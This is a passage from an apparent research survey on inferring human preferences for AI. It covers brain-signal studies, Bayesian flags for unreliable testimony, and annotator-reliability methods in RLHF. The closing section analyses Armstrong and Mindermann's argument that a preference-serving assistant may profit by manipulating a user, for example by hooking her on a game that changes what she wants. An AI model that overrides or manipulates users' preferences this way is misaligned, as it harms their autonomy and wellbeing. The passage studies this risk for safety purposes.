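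Khaw and colleagues found reason to doubt that the link extends to environmental goods. Thirty participants looked at six items of each of four kinds in a scanner, then valued them outside it.

| Kind of good | How participants valued it | Did activity in value areas track the values? |
|---|---|---|
| Snack foods | Bids in an auction that rewards honesty | Yes |
| Consumer goods | Choices between pairs, one of which counted | Yes |
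| Daily activities | Unpaid ratings of how pleasant they would be | Yes |
| Environmental proposals | Survey answers about paying higher utility bills | No |

Participants answered the environmental questions with reasonable care. They answered each question three times, and their answers did not change significantly. Fifteen people also bid on the same proposals and chose between them, and their bids and choices agreed moderately well with the survey. The proposals seem to have held participants' attention in the scanner too, since the overall pattern of brain activity resembled that for the other goods. Yet participants' ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded less to the environmental proposals than to the snacks, even though they said they would pay more for the proposals.

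The survey may have failed because participants worked out a respectable sum and repeated it, without valuing the proposal the way they valued a chocolate bar. In 12 participants, stated values tracked activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area associated with cognitive control rather than value. These participants also took longer to answer. But the researchers had selected them because their stated values correlated positively with activity across the whole brain, so this finding is only suggestive.

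Or perhaps the scan missed a real value. A person may want a distant wetland to survive without ever expecting to visit it, and the brain may handle that wish differently from the expected pleasure of a snack. People may also differ in how they value such things, so no pattern shows up in the average. Hypothetical questions can produce weaker brain signals, although the unpaid ratings of daily activities did track signals in the value areas. With only 30 people and six proposals, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation.

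Better experiments could rule out some of these explanations. But suppose a perfect scanner confirmed that the value areas do not respond to how much people say they value wetlands. If the designers' theory defined a preference as activity in those areas, the checker should discount the survey. Armstrong's theory instead defines a preference as a comparison in a person's own mental model. Under that theory, if participants sincerely compared a future with the wetland to one without it, the checker should discount the scan.

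The brain scans could not show which of these theories was right. Researchers call these areas "value areas" because activity there matched what people said and did about other goods. When the activity doesn't match, that earlier agreement gives no independent reason to believe the scan. Khaw and colleagues say their results do not challenge the established validity of the survey method.

### A weak detector that makes lying unprofitable

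In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) used brain data to give people a reason to tell the truth about how much they value public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they help to pay. For example, if the residents of a block of flats split the cost of a security guard according to how much each says the guard is worth to them, every resident has a reason to name a low figure.

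Economists have proved that no set of rules based on reports alone can always solve this problem. Ideal rules would buy the good exactly when it is worth its cost to the group, make honesty each person's best policy, raise enough money, and leave nobody expecting a loss. Krajbich and colleagues showed that rules can do all four if they also use a brain measurement. They called such a set of rules a neurally informed mechanism.

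In each of 50 rounds, a participant in a scanner joined a group of 5 to 25 people and learned what an abstract good was worth to them, either a low amount ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). The experimenters induced these values by paying participants according to them, so they knew the true answers. The good cost $5 per person. Participants reported a high or a low value, and the group bought the good if the reported values totaled more than the cost. A computer program later guessed from each scan whether the value was high or low, and anyone whose report differed from the guess paid a higher tax.

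The program was not very accurate. It was right 60% of the time in a calibration experiment with 14 people, and the researchers told the 10 people in the main experiment that figure. In the main experiment it was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of four percentage points, so it may have been no better than guessing. Participants still almost always told the truth. They reported high values correctly 99.5% of the time and low values 96.5% of the time.

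The scheme produced 93% of the surplus that groups could have achieved if everyone's value had been public knowledge. The best rules without brain data would have produced 23%, a figure that comes from theory rather than from another group of participants.

A program this weak was enough because it only had to make lying unprofitable on average. In a simplified version of the scheme, suppose the program guesses correctly with probability *a*, and a person pays a penalty *P* when their report doesn't match its guess. An honest person pays with probability 1 − *a* and a liar with probability *a*, so lying raises the expected penalty by (2*a* − 1)*P*. At 60% accuracy, this is 0.2*P*. If a lie would save someone $1 in tax, any penalty above $5 means that lying loses money on average. Under the actual tax rules, people with low values did better by reporting honestly at any accuracy above 50%,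 and people with high values did so above 55%.

Identifying individual liars is much harder. When lies are rare, a checker that flagged every mismatch would mostly flag honest people, as would a lie detector for speech. The tax scheme also often penalises honest people, but it can make up for this by sharing out any surplus. Krajbich and colleagues calculated that people with either kind of value could expect to gain overall if the program's accuracy exceeded 60%, which it did not in the main experiment.

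The scheme also depends on how accurate people believe the program is. Participants got no feedback during the experiment, and afterwards they guessed that the program had been right 64% of the time. If the tax made them honest, it did so because of this belief rather than the program's actual accuracy. People who used such a system every day might discover how often it was wrong, and its developer would have a motive to exaggerate its accuracy.

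We also don't know how far the result applies outside the laboratory. The program examined the brain's response to a screen showing a dollar amount, so it may have been distinguishing large numbers from small ones. A resident isn't shown a dollar amount for what a security guard is worth to her. An AI assistant would also struggle to copy the scheme, because it would have to charge its users for apparent lies. But it would not need an fMRI scanner. Krajbich and colleagues point out that any informative signal would work, such as the size of a person's pupils, and a checker could combine several weak signals.

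### Forecasting what crowds will choose

Brain data perform better relative to behavioural data when the task is to forecast what other people will do. In the crowdfunding study by Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 30 volunteers in a scanner decided whether to put money into 36 Kickstarter documentary projects. Half of the projects later reached their funding targets. Classifying these outcomes from the volunteers' choices and ratings was 52.9% accurate, not significantly better than chance. Classifying them from activity in selected brain areas was 59.1% accurate. In a second study with 32 volunteers, accuracy was 55.8% from choices and ratings and 61.1% from brain activity.

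These advantages are small, and the method they were compared with is weak. In the first study, 83% of the projects whose picture showed a face reached their funding target, compared with 50% of those with pictures of text and 17% of those with pictures of a place. With hindsight, predicting success for the faces and failure for the places, and guessing at random for the rest, would have been right about 72% of the time. Brain activity was still linked to funding after the researchers controlled for the type of picture, but looking at the pictures would have been a cheaper way to forecast the results.

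The 2025 study by Genevsky and colleagues, in which volunteers' choices forecast only the decisions of people like them, reused scans from this earlier research, so it is not an independent confirmation. It does show how the value of brain data depends on the sample. The researchers divided the online participants into quarters by how closely they matched the volunteers in age, education, income and similar traits. The table shows how much of the variation in projects' or videos' popularity each kind of evidence explained.

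| Online participants | Volunteers' choices | Volunteers' brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | Under 1% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% | 27% |

In the crowdfunding experiment, choices were about as informative as brain activity when the volunteers resembled the crowd, and the two together were more informative than either alone. The video experiment is harder to interpret because the volunteers' choices failed to forecast the crowd's even in the most similar quarter, which an unrepresentative sample can't explain. The volunteers and the online participants made their choices under somewhat different conditions, which may have weakened the match.

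Genevsky and colleagues suggest that people's first emotional reactions are more alike than their later weighing of reasons. In their data, responses in the nucleus accumbens were more similar across volunteers than responses in the medial prefrontal cortex. If they are right, accumbens activity is more useful for predicting a market than for helping an individual, because an assistant serving one person needs to know how she differs from everyone else. Like clicks, accumbens activity may also fail to show which videos people will be glad to have watched.

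The most useful brain area to measure may depend on the kind of choice. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* reports that activity in the anterior insula, an area linked to unpleasant anticipation, gave the most generalizable forecasts of stock prices. This may be because investors have to weigh uncertain gains against uncertain losses. A rule for when to trust brain data would therefore have to specify both the brain area and the kind of choice.

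### Training AI on brain signals

Some researchers now use brain signals to guide AI systems directly. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ten people rated AI-generated images as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A decoder trained on the recordings predicted these ratings with 80.7% accuracy.

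The researchers then used the decoder to steer image generators. Whenever the decoder predicted dissatisfaction, another model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt for a new attempt. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that participants found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the brain signal. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first attempts, and a model that criticises an image and rewrites the prompt may well produce a better image without any EEG data. Running the same procedure with the decoder's outputs shuffled would be a better test.

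The decoder also can't detect misleading ratings, because it was trained on ratings. If participants praise images out of politeness, it will learn to treat the accompanying brain activity as satisfaction. Zhang and colleagues also discarded trials in which a participant rated the same image inconsistently, so the 80.7% applies to the clearer cases. They designed the system for people whose illness makes it hard to speak or move. EEG could be a valuable way for these people to communicate, but the decoder's outputs would also be hardest to check for them, and all ten participants in the study were healthy.

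*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explains that related work with robots and games often relies on a brief EEG signal that occurs when someone perceives an error. The paper proposes supplementing EEG with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) reports that people's fNIRS signals can be mapped to how well an AI agent performs. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses a limited set of fNIRS recordings in training.

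Brain signals are most useful when people agree on what success looks like. They may show that an observer noticed a robot drop a cup, but not whether she wanted tea or coffee in it. Other research on "brain alignment" does not concern preferences. For example, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained to match or mismatch fMRI recordings, to see how this affected the models' command of language.

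Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding brain signals to RLHF. The model would learn to maximise the average of

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and B(x, y) is a value-related brain signal. The last term discourages the new model, π, from moving too far from a reference model, π_ref. The numbers α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

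Choosing α, the weight given to the brain signal, involves a normative assumption, because recordings can't show how much that signal should count against a rating. If α is large, training would favour answers that activate the brain's value areas even when people rate them badly. The brain signal B could also come from a model that predicts brain activity, in which case the model's errors would affect training too.

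Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, offers the idea as theory and does not test it. He also suggests weighting each rating by how reliable it seems, based on brain signals of confidence. This is closer to what a checker would do because it treats the brain signal as evidence about the rating, not as a second reward. But annotators can be confident and wrong, so this would not catch sincere mistakes or well-rehearsed lies.

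### Resistance and mental privacy

People who don't want a system to measure their preferences can often spoil the measurement. In a brain scan, they would only have to move their head. Smith and colleagues offered participants a $10 bonus for keeping still, but eight of the 35 moved too much for the researchers to use their scans. A checker should therefore treat an unusable scan as missing evidence, not as a sign of dishonesty. Subtler interference, such as thinking about a favourite meal while looking at a disliked one, might be harder to notice.

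Krajbich and colleagues accept that their scheme might fail if participants could interfere with the scanner. They argue that participants have a reason to cooperate, because an honest person expects to earn more when the program is more accurate. A checker that used scans only to catch misleading statements would not give its users this reason to cooperate.

People may also have good reasons to refuse brain measurements. A person can decline to answer a question, but once she puts on a headset she can't easily stop herself from reacting. Zhang and colleagues call for informed consent, encryption and safeguards against decoding private thoughts and feelings without permission. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that using brain data as a general resource for training AI will probably increase the incentives to collect it outside clinics and research labs.

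Consent is especially difficult because brain recordings may reveal more in future than they do today. Donoso sees this as an advantage, since new discoveries could extract further signals from existing data. But someone who agrees to a scan to study their snack preferences can't know what else the recording might one day reveal. A checker could reduce this risk by deleting the recording and keeping only its verdict, such as "this rating looked uncertain". Nobody could then re-examine the verdict, though, if the assumptions behind it turned out to be wrong.

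## Computing the flag and discounting the evidence

A verdict such as "this rating looked uncertain" has to be calculated. The simplest method uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence, and treats both the person's preferences and whether her words are currently any guide to them as unknown. The second unknown is a hidden reliability state, and the flag is the probability that this state is "unreliable".

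### One customer and three channels

Suppose the canteen customer says she wants fruit and takes cake, while a brain reading points to cake. Before any of this, the checker gives fruit and cake even odds. It also needs written figures for how each channel behaves:

- When her speech is reliable, she names the dessert she prefers 95% of the time.
- When her speech is unreliable, she says "fruit" 90% of the time whatever she prefers, because fruit is the respectable answer.
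- Her choice matches her preference 80% of the time.
- The brain reading matches it 60% of the time.

These figures are invented, though some laboratory decoders do reach about 60%. The last figure depends on the setting, which is how a reliability condition about audiences enters the calculation. If colleagues are listening, the checker starts with a 60% chance that her speech is unreliable, compared with 10% if she is alone.

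In the public case, the checker considers four combinations of preference and reliability. For each, the checker multiplies the even odds, the probability of the reliability state, and the probabilities that she would say "fruit", take cake, and show a brain reading for cake.

| Preference | Speech | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Reliable | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.0152 |
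| Fruit | Unreliable | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.0216 |
| Cake | Reliable | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.0048 |
| Cake | Unreliable | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.1296 |

The four results add up to 0.1712. The two "unreliable" rows make up 0.1512 of that, so the flag rises from 0.6 to 0.88. The two "fruit" rows make up 0.0368, so the probability that she prefers fruit is 0.21. A system that had no reliability state and always treated her words as 95% accurate would have put that probability at 0.76.

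When she has no audience, the checker replaces 0.4 and 0.6 in the second position with 0.9 and 0.1. The four results become 0.0342, 0.0036, 0.0108 and 0.0216, which add up to 0.0702. The flag is now 0.0252/0.0702, or 0.36, and the probability of fruit is 0.0378/0.0702, or 0.54. She said the same word and took the same cake, but the checker now gives fruit and cake nearly equal probability.

The discount is easier to see as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the word "fruit" is from someone who prefers fruit than from someone who prefers cake. The ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, for speech known to be reliable, but it falls to 7 in private and about 1.6 in public. Her choice and the brain reading together favour cake by a factor of 6, so her words narrowly outweigh them in private but are far too weak to do so in public.

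The calculation has therefore already discounted her words when it produces the flag. If a system reran the calculation with 0.88 as its starting suspicion, it would count the same evidence twice and put fruit at 0.16.

The discount also depends on what she says. If she had said "cake" in front of her colleagues, her answer would have favoured cake by a factor of 5.5, because an unreliable speaker rarely gives that answer. The job applicant's admission that she can never work weekends is credible for the same reason.

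### The same evidence with the suspicion moved

Now suppose the designers trust what people say but distrust what they choose at the counter, where the cake sits at eye level. They assume that speech is always in its reliable state and that choice is unreliable with probability 0.6. When choice is unreliable, the customer takes cake 90% of the time whatever she prefers. Otherwise, her choice matches her preference 80% of the time, as before.

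If she prefers fruit, the chance that she takes cake is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.62. If she prefers cake, it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.86. The full products are:

- for fruit, 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.62 × 0.4 = 0.1178
- for cake, 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.86 × 0.6 = 0.0129

The probability of fruit is 0.1178/0.1307, or 0.90. The flag now falls on her choice, at 0.85.

So the same three observations give fruit a probability of 0.21 or 0.90, depending only on which channel the designers suspected beforehand. Each version of the checker also produces a confident flag that seems to confirm the suspicion. Designers who suspected both channels equally, with a prior of 0.6 for each, would get flags of 0.80 on speech and 0.74 on choice. Their probability for fruit would be 0.44, which more fairly reflects how inconclusive the evidence is.

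### When every channel agrees

Suppose instead that in public the customer says "fruit", takes fruit and has a brain reading that indicates fruit. The four results are 0.0912, 0.1296, 0.0008 and 0.0216, which add up to 0.2432. The probability of fruit is 0.91 and the flag is 0.62, hardly above its starting value of 0.6. Her words alone would have raised the flag to 0.73, since unreliable speakers often say "fruit", but the other two channels match her words and bring it down.

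That is sensible if the channels fail separately. But she may have just come from a wellness talk that makes people ask for fruit, take it and respond to the sight of it, whatever they would otherwise want. The model has no state for this, so it treats the three signals as corroborating one another even though the talk caused them all.

Designers can add such a state if they think of it. If the talk has affected one customer in ten and always produces this pattern, agreement raises the probability that she is one of them from 0.10 to 0.31, and the probability of fruit drops to 0.78. But the checker then also discounts evidence from people who simply like fruit. Only evidence from outside the three channels, such as a list of who attended the talk, could distinguish the two groups.

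### Published models that combine several kinds of feedback

Robotics researchers already have a general method for this kind of multiplication. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed them. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. Someone who says "do not go into the water" could have told the robot to stand still, so standing still is probably not what they want.

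The recipe links each option to the robot behaviour it would lead to, then applies the Boltzmann model, in which people favour better options with a reliability β. With several signals c₁ to cₙ and a reward function r, the combined likelihood is

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = ∏ᵢ exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ_c exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(c)))

where ψᵢ translates an option of type i into behaviour and the sum runs over all the options of that type. Each channel has its own β. Multiplying the terms assumes that once the person's preferences are fixed, an error in one channel makes an error in another no more likely, which is the assumption that the wellness talk breaks.

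If the customer's two desserts differ by one unit of reward, a choice that is right 80% of the time has a β of ln 4, or 1.39. The brain reading has a β of 0.41, and reliable speech has a β of 2.94. No β fits unreliable speech. At a β of zero she would say "fruit" half the time, but she says it nine times in ten. A low β describes someone who answers carelessly, whereas the customer's answers in front of her colleagues are biased in a known direction. A checker meant to catch deception needs to represent that bias, and the reliability state lets it do so.

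*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the recipe for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations. Someone still has to choose the values of β, and researchers have often used one default value for everything. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues measured β instead. They gave people a known goal, asked for feedback that would serve it, and found the β that best explained the responses. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, with only five responses for each of four practice goals.

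In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. If a person never errs, their true goal remains among the best explanations of their behaviour however low β is. But if they err once, the probability of that error under their true goal shrinks exponentially as β grows, so a system that overestimates β soon rules that goal out. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that designers who can't measure reliability should guess low. Fitting β also helped when people's errors were systematic rather than random, although the Boltzmann model is then strictly wrong.

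A robot can also estimate reliability as it learns. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot arm infers a "situational confidence" together with the person's goal. If no goal on its list explains how the person is moving the arm, confidence should fall and the robot's belief should stay spread evenly over the list. The confidence estimate thus both flags the evidence and discounts it. Low confidence may mean that the person is clumsy, or that they care about something the designers left off the list.

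### Estimating reliability from disagreement between people

Companies that train chatbots mostly have large numbers of ratings and no known goals to check them against. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual training method assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Several recent methods drop the related assumption that all annotators are equally reliable.

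Most of them use expectation-maximisation, which Dawid and Skene applied to unreliable observers in 1979. The algorithm estimates the right answers, scores each annotator against those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change. One model in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a hidden variable with two modes, much like the customer's reliability state.

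Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate a confusion matrix for every annotator, which is a table of how often the annotator answers "first", "tie" or "second" when each of those is the true answer. The matrix can capture a bias toward a particular answer as well as carelessness. In MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, the average reliability score was 0.646, where 1 is perfect.

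The method then uses the scores to discard comparisons that it infers to be ties and to give the rest more weight when reliable annotators agree. The share of comparisons counted as ties rises from 12% under simple vote-counting to 29%. The weights of the remaining comparisons differ only moderately. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3-to-2 split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51.

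When Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the weighting step it reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the re-estimated labels. Dropping the comparisons that annotators were least sure about gave 36.1%, which suggests that people's own sense of their reliability was less useful than their record of agreement with others.

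Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, judge each label separately, and they let the model in training help. Let p be the model's current probability that the answer the annotator picked really is better, and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The confidence in the label is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 picks an answer the model gives a 5% chance (p = 0.05), w is 0.32. Discounting labels this way raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on MultiPref from 36.7% to 41.1%, and gains in other experiments reached 7 points. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign a high p to wrong labels, and the method would then fail to remove the errors it was designed for.

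These results show that weighting labels by reliability can produce chatbots that score better. They are weaker evidence that the methods identify what annotators wanted, because a language model scores the benchmark. Huang and colleagues also got gains on a dataset without annotator identities, using each rating's position in the record as a stand-in. The lowest reliability scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items, so a low score often reflected too little data.

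*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers ordinary chatbot users who occasionally see two answers and click on one. The answers come from two different models, one stronger than the other, so attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than careless users, who click at random. A user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, picks the stronger model's answer with probability ½ + η(μ − ½), where μ is the share of cases in which people would prefer that answer.

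Cai and Li point out that the formula cannot determine both attentiveness and μ from clicks alone, however many there are. A fully attentive user with μ at 0.6 picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with an attentiveness of only 0.2 and μ at 1. To tell these cases apart, the designers need outside information, such as a separate estimate of μ from experts.

In tests with 400 simulated users, keeping only the most attentive 80% raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model. With real users, the system would also discard clicks from people who honestly like the weaker model's short, plain answers, because they would look careless.

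All these methods infer reliability from agreement with other annotators, with the model, or with the typical user. An error that most people share therefore looks like accuracy, and the few who avoid it look unreliable. The methods also cannot easily distinguish a poor annotator from one with different tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons between two.

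### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

An assistant with a single user can't compare her with other people, but it can compare different kinds of evidence from her. In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, Sammy Martin proposed doing this with a "dual channel" learner. One part would learn from her actions, and the other from whether she approved of things the AI had done or proposed. The learner would treat differences between the two as signs of bias.

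Martin noted that earlier work, including the method of Jeon and colleagues, had pooled sources to improve accuracy but had not used the differences between them to study bias. As a first step, he proposed checking whether the two kinds of learner behave differently at all when trained on the same people.

The idea works only for biases that affect the two channels differently. Martin's example is racial bias, since people may act on prejudices they would not approve of. If an irrelevant number raises both what someone pays and what they think is a fair price, comparing the two would not reveal the bias. Martin thought the comparison would still help somewhat even if preferences and biases were very hard to separate, unless switching from action to approval changed the preferences more than the biases.

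In the canteen, the customer might approve when the assistant proposes fruit and then take cake. Approving and acting must differ in some way, but the two calculations above show that we can infer little from this difference alone. Martin's view that approval is usually less biased than action amounts to giving approval a lower prior probability of being unreliable. That may be wrong when people give up nothing by approving and others are watching.

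*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources narrow down a person's reward function further than either alone, provided each rules out something the other leaves open. It also says that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same. An assistant might therefore learn more by watching what the customer does and approves of in several canteens, some with the fruit in front, than by adding another source in the same canteen.

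### What to do with flagged evidence

The table applies different responses to the public example, in which the flag on "fruit" was 0.88.

| Response | Probability that she prefers fruit |
|---|---|
| Ignore the flag and treat her words as 95% accurate | 0.76 |
| Down-weight her words, as the model does | 0.21 |
| Exclude her words | 0.14 |
| Reverse them, as if "fruit" were a 95% accurate sign of cake | 0.01 |
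| Widen the uncertainty to cover both assumptions about which channel fails | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| Ask again in private | 0.66 if she says "fruit", 0.02 if she says "cake" |

Down-weighting is the best default when designers know roughly how often a channel fails and in which direction. It keeps whatever information the evidence still carries and reduces the evidence's influence gradually as the flag's value rises.

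Excluding flagged answers makes sense when the flag is close to certain and the answers carry no information, as when a bot fills in a survey. Exclusion does little harm in the public example, but in the private one it would lower the probability of fruit from 0.54 to 0.14, so underestimating how much information flagged answers carry is not always the safer error.

Excluding inconsistent people can also change whose views count. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of the annotators rated the material about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so dropping inconsistent people pushes the average towards "harmful". Demographics, politics and psychology explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not have screened these people out beforehand, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn against seeing them as simply bad annotators.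 Someone also has to judge how many people to drop. In Cai and Li's simulations, keeping 80% worked best when most users were attentive, but stricter filtering did better when more of them were careless.

Reversing a statement needs much stronger grounds than discounting it. The customer's unreliable speech is no reason to infer the opposite, because she would say "fruit" either way. Reversal requires someone who tends to say the opposite of what they want, such as a buyer who criticizes a carpet he hopes to get cheaply. Suppose an unreliable customer named the wrong dessert 80% of the time. If the prior probability that she is unreliable were 0.6, she would say "fruit" with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 if she preferred fruit, and 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 if she preferred cake. Both come to 0.50, so the statement would be no evidence either way, and it would count as evidence for cake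 only if the prior were above 0.6.

For a single label, the formula given by Cao and colleagues reverses the direction of training only if the annotator is wrong more often than right. They write that the reversal happens when confidence in a label approaches zero, but training pulls the model's probability p towards w, and w is higher than p whenever the annotator's reliability is above 50%. In the example above, the model would move from 0.05 towards 0.32, which is still in the annotator's direction but with much less force.

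Widening the uncertainty suits cases where two channels conflict and nobody knows which assumption has failed. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) describe a case like the canteen customer's, in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. If one method is confident about toast and another about cake, multiplying their likelihoods gives every possible preference a tiny score, and the highest-scoring one may be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the system fall back on a broader range of possibilities.

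Multitask Inverse Reward Design simulates an agent that serves the first inferred preference on some share of occasions and the second on the rest. It then finds a single preference that would explain this mixed behavior, and repeats the process with different shares to build a range of preferences. Acting on any preference in the range is provably no worse for Alice than acting on the worse of the two originals.

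They also tested the method in a toy kitchen. When one source favours cake and the other toast, a cautious robot using this method makes dough, which is useful for both, and would ideally then wait. A variant allows for each source being partly wrong. If both sources also mildly favour pasta, the variant doesn't use the flour, because dough can't become pasta. This extra caution means the robot gets less done. The original method trusts whatever the two sources agree on, so, like the checker after the wellness talk, it can't guard against a mistake they share.

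Another of their examples shows why a range can be better than an average. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. Her options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. A system that averaged the two sets of priorities would buy the five-hour flight. A system that considered the whole range between them would find that any of the four could be right and ask her.

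Asking again is often the best response if there is time, but the conditions have to change. If the canteen customer repeats "fruit" in front of the same colleagues, and her speech is in the same state as before, the probability that she wants fruit rises only from 0.215 to 0.225. An answer given in private would change it much more, in either direction. This assumes she answers afresh, but in practice she may repeat herself to seem consistent.

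Jeon and colleagues show how a system could choose its next question. For each kind of feedback, it calculates the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the person's preferences, and it can subtract a penalty for the person's time. In their tests, demonstrations were the most useful at first and comparisons later on. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice also depends on β, because comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes. A robot that overestimates someone's skill may therefore keep asking for demonstrations that the person does badly, when a few simple comparisons would be more informative.

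## Detecting that the AI has influenced the evidence

An AI that chooses which questions to ask can also influence the answers. If an AI canteen assistant asks "Fruit as usual?", the customer may agree more often than if it had asked what she wants. Over several months, the assistant might change what she wants as well as what she says. A checker that monitors only the customer would miss the cause, so it also needs a way to detect the AI's influence.

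### Override as regret

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a way to detect that an AI has influenced the evidence. They start with a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. A person's policy includes what they would do after such an advert, or even after forced brain surgery. An observer who has attributed preferences to the person can then look for situations in which the person's behaviour serves those preferences badly.

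An AI's action that creates such a situation is an override, and Armstrong and Mindermann identify it by its high regret. Let V_R(a) be how well things turn out, judged by reward function R, when the AI takes action a and the person then behaves as they would. The regret of the action is

max_b V_R(b) − V_R(a)

where b stands for any action open to the AI.

In their model, the AI acts only once. It either leaves the person alone or picks some other reward function and makes the person pursue that instead. Suppose the canteen assistant can leave a customer to order fruit, or hook her on a game that awards badges for buying cake. If it starts the game, she buys cake every day. Three explanations fit everything she does, with and without the game:

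- She is rational throughout, and she wants cake and badges whenever the game is running.
- The game has taken control of her behaviour, but by coincidence it makes her do exactly what she wants.
- She wants fruit throughout, and the game stops her acting on that.

Starting the game has high regret only if the last explanation is right. Her purchases can't show which explanation is right, so the checker must assume which of her preferences count, such as the ones she had before the assistant acted.

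The definition also has no natural baseline. The formula compares the AI's action with everything else it could have done, including turning the customer into someone who pursues fruit with perfect consistency. The definition therefore counts an assistant as overriding her to some extent if it leaves her alone and she sometimes gives in to cake, but not if it hypnotises her into never touching cake again. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge the problem and say that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

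A checker could instead use what the customer would have done without the assistant as its baseline. It would then no longer penalize an assistant for leaving her alone, but the hypnosis would still count as an improvement. To classify the hypnosis as an override, the theory would have to include the customer's wish to make up her own mind and give that wish more weight than the benefit of eating fruit for life.

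### When an override pays

An AI that tries to satisfy someone's preferences may have a reason to override them. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the customer just wants fruit, and gives a 1% chance to the theory that her real preferences include whatever a game makes her want. Because the assistant designs the game, it can make her want something very easy to provide, such as tapping a button in the app.

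The figures here are invented, but the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's. If the assistant leaves the customer alone, the outcome is worth 10 on either theory. If it starts the game, there is a 1% chance that all the tapping is worth 100 to her. There is a 99% chance that the game only distracts her a little from her fruit, and the outcome is worth 9.5. The expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4

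so the assistant starts the game, although it is almost certain that the game makes her worse off.

If she simply wants fruit, the regret is only 0.5. A checker that flags an override only when the regret is at least 1 would miss this case. A threshold of 0.1 would catch it, but might also flag a badly timed reminder.

With these numbers, the assistant gains from the game whenever it gives the unlikely theory a chance above about 0.55%. If it could find a want worth 1,000, a chance of 0.05% would be nearly enough. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes it worth acting on an improbable belief. Designers could limit the problem by capping how much any single want can be worth. With a cap of 10, the game would be worth only 9.5 and the assistant would leave her alone.

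A cap would not help if the customer served her own preferences badly. If her lapses reduced the value of leaving her alone to 8, the assistant could gain 2 by forcing her to eat fruit every time. Other researchers argued in 2017 that a robot serving people's preferences should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such a robot would take control away from that person.

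### Learning that the AI cannot steer

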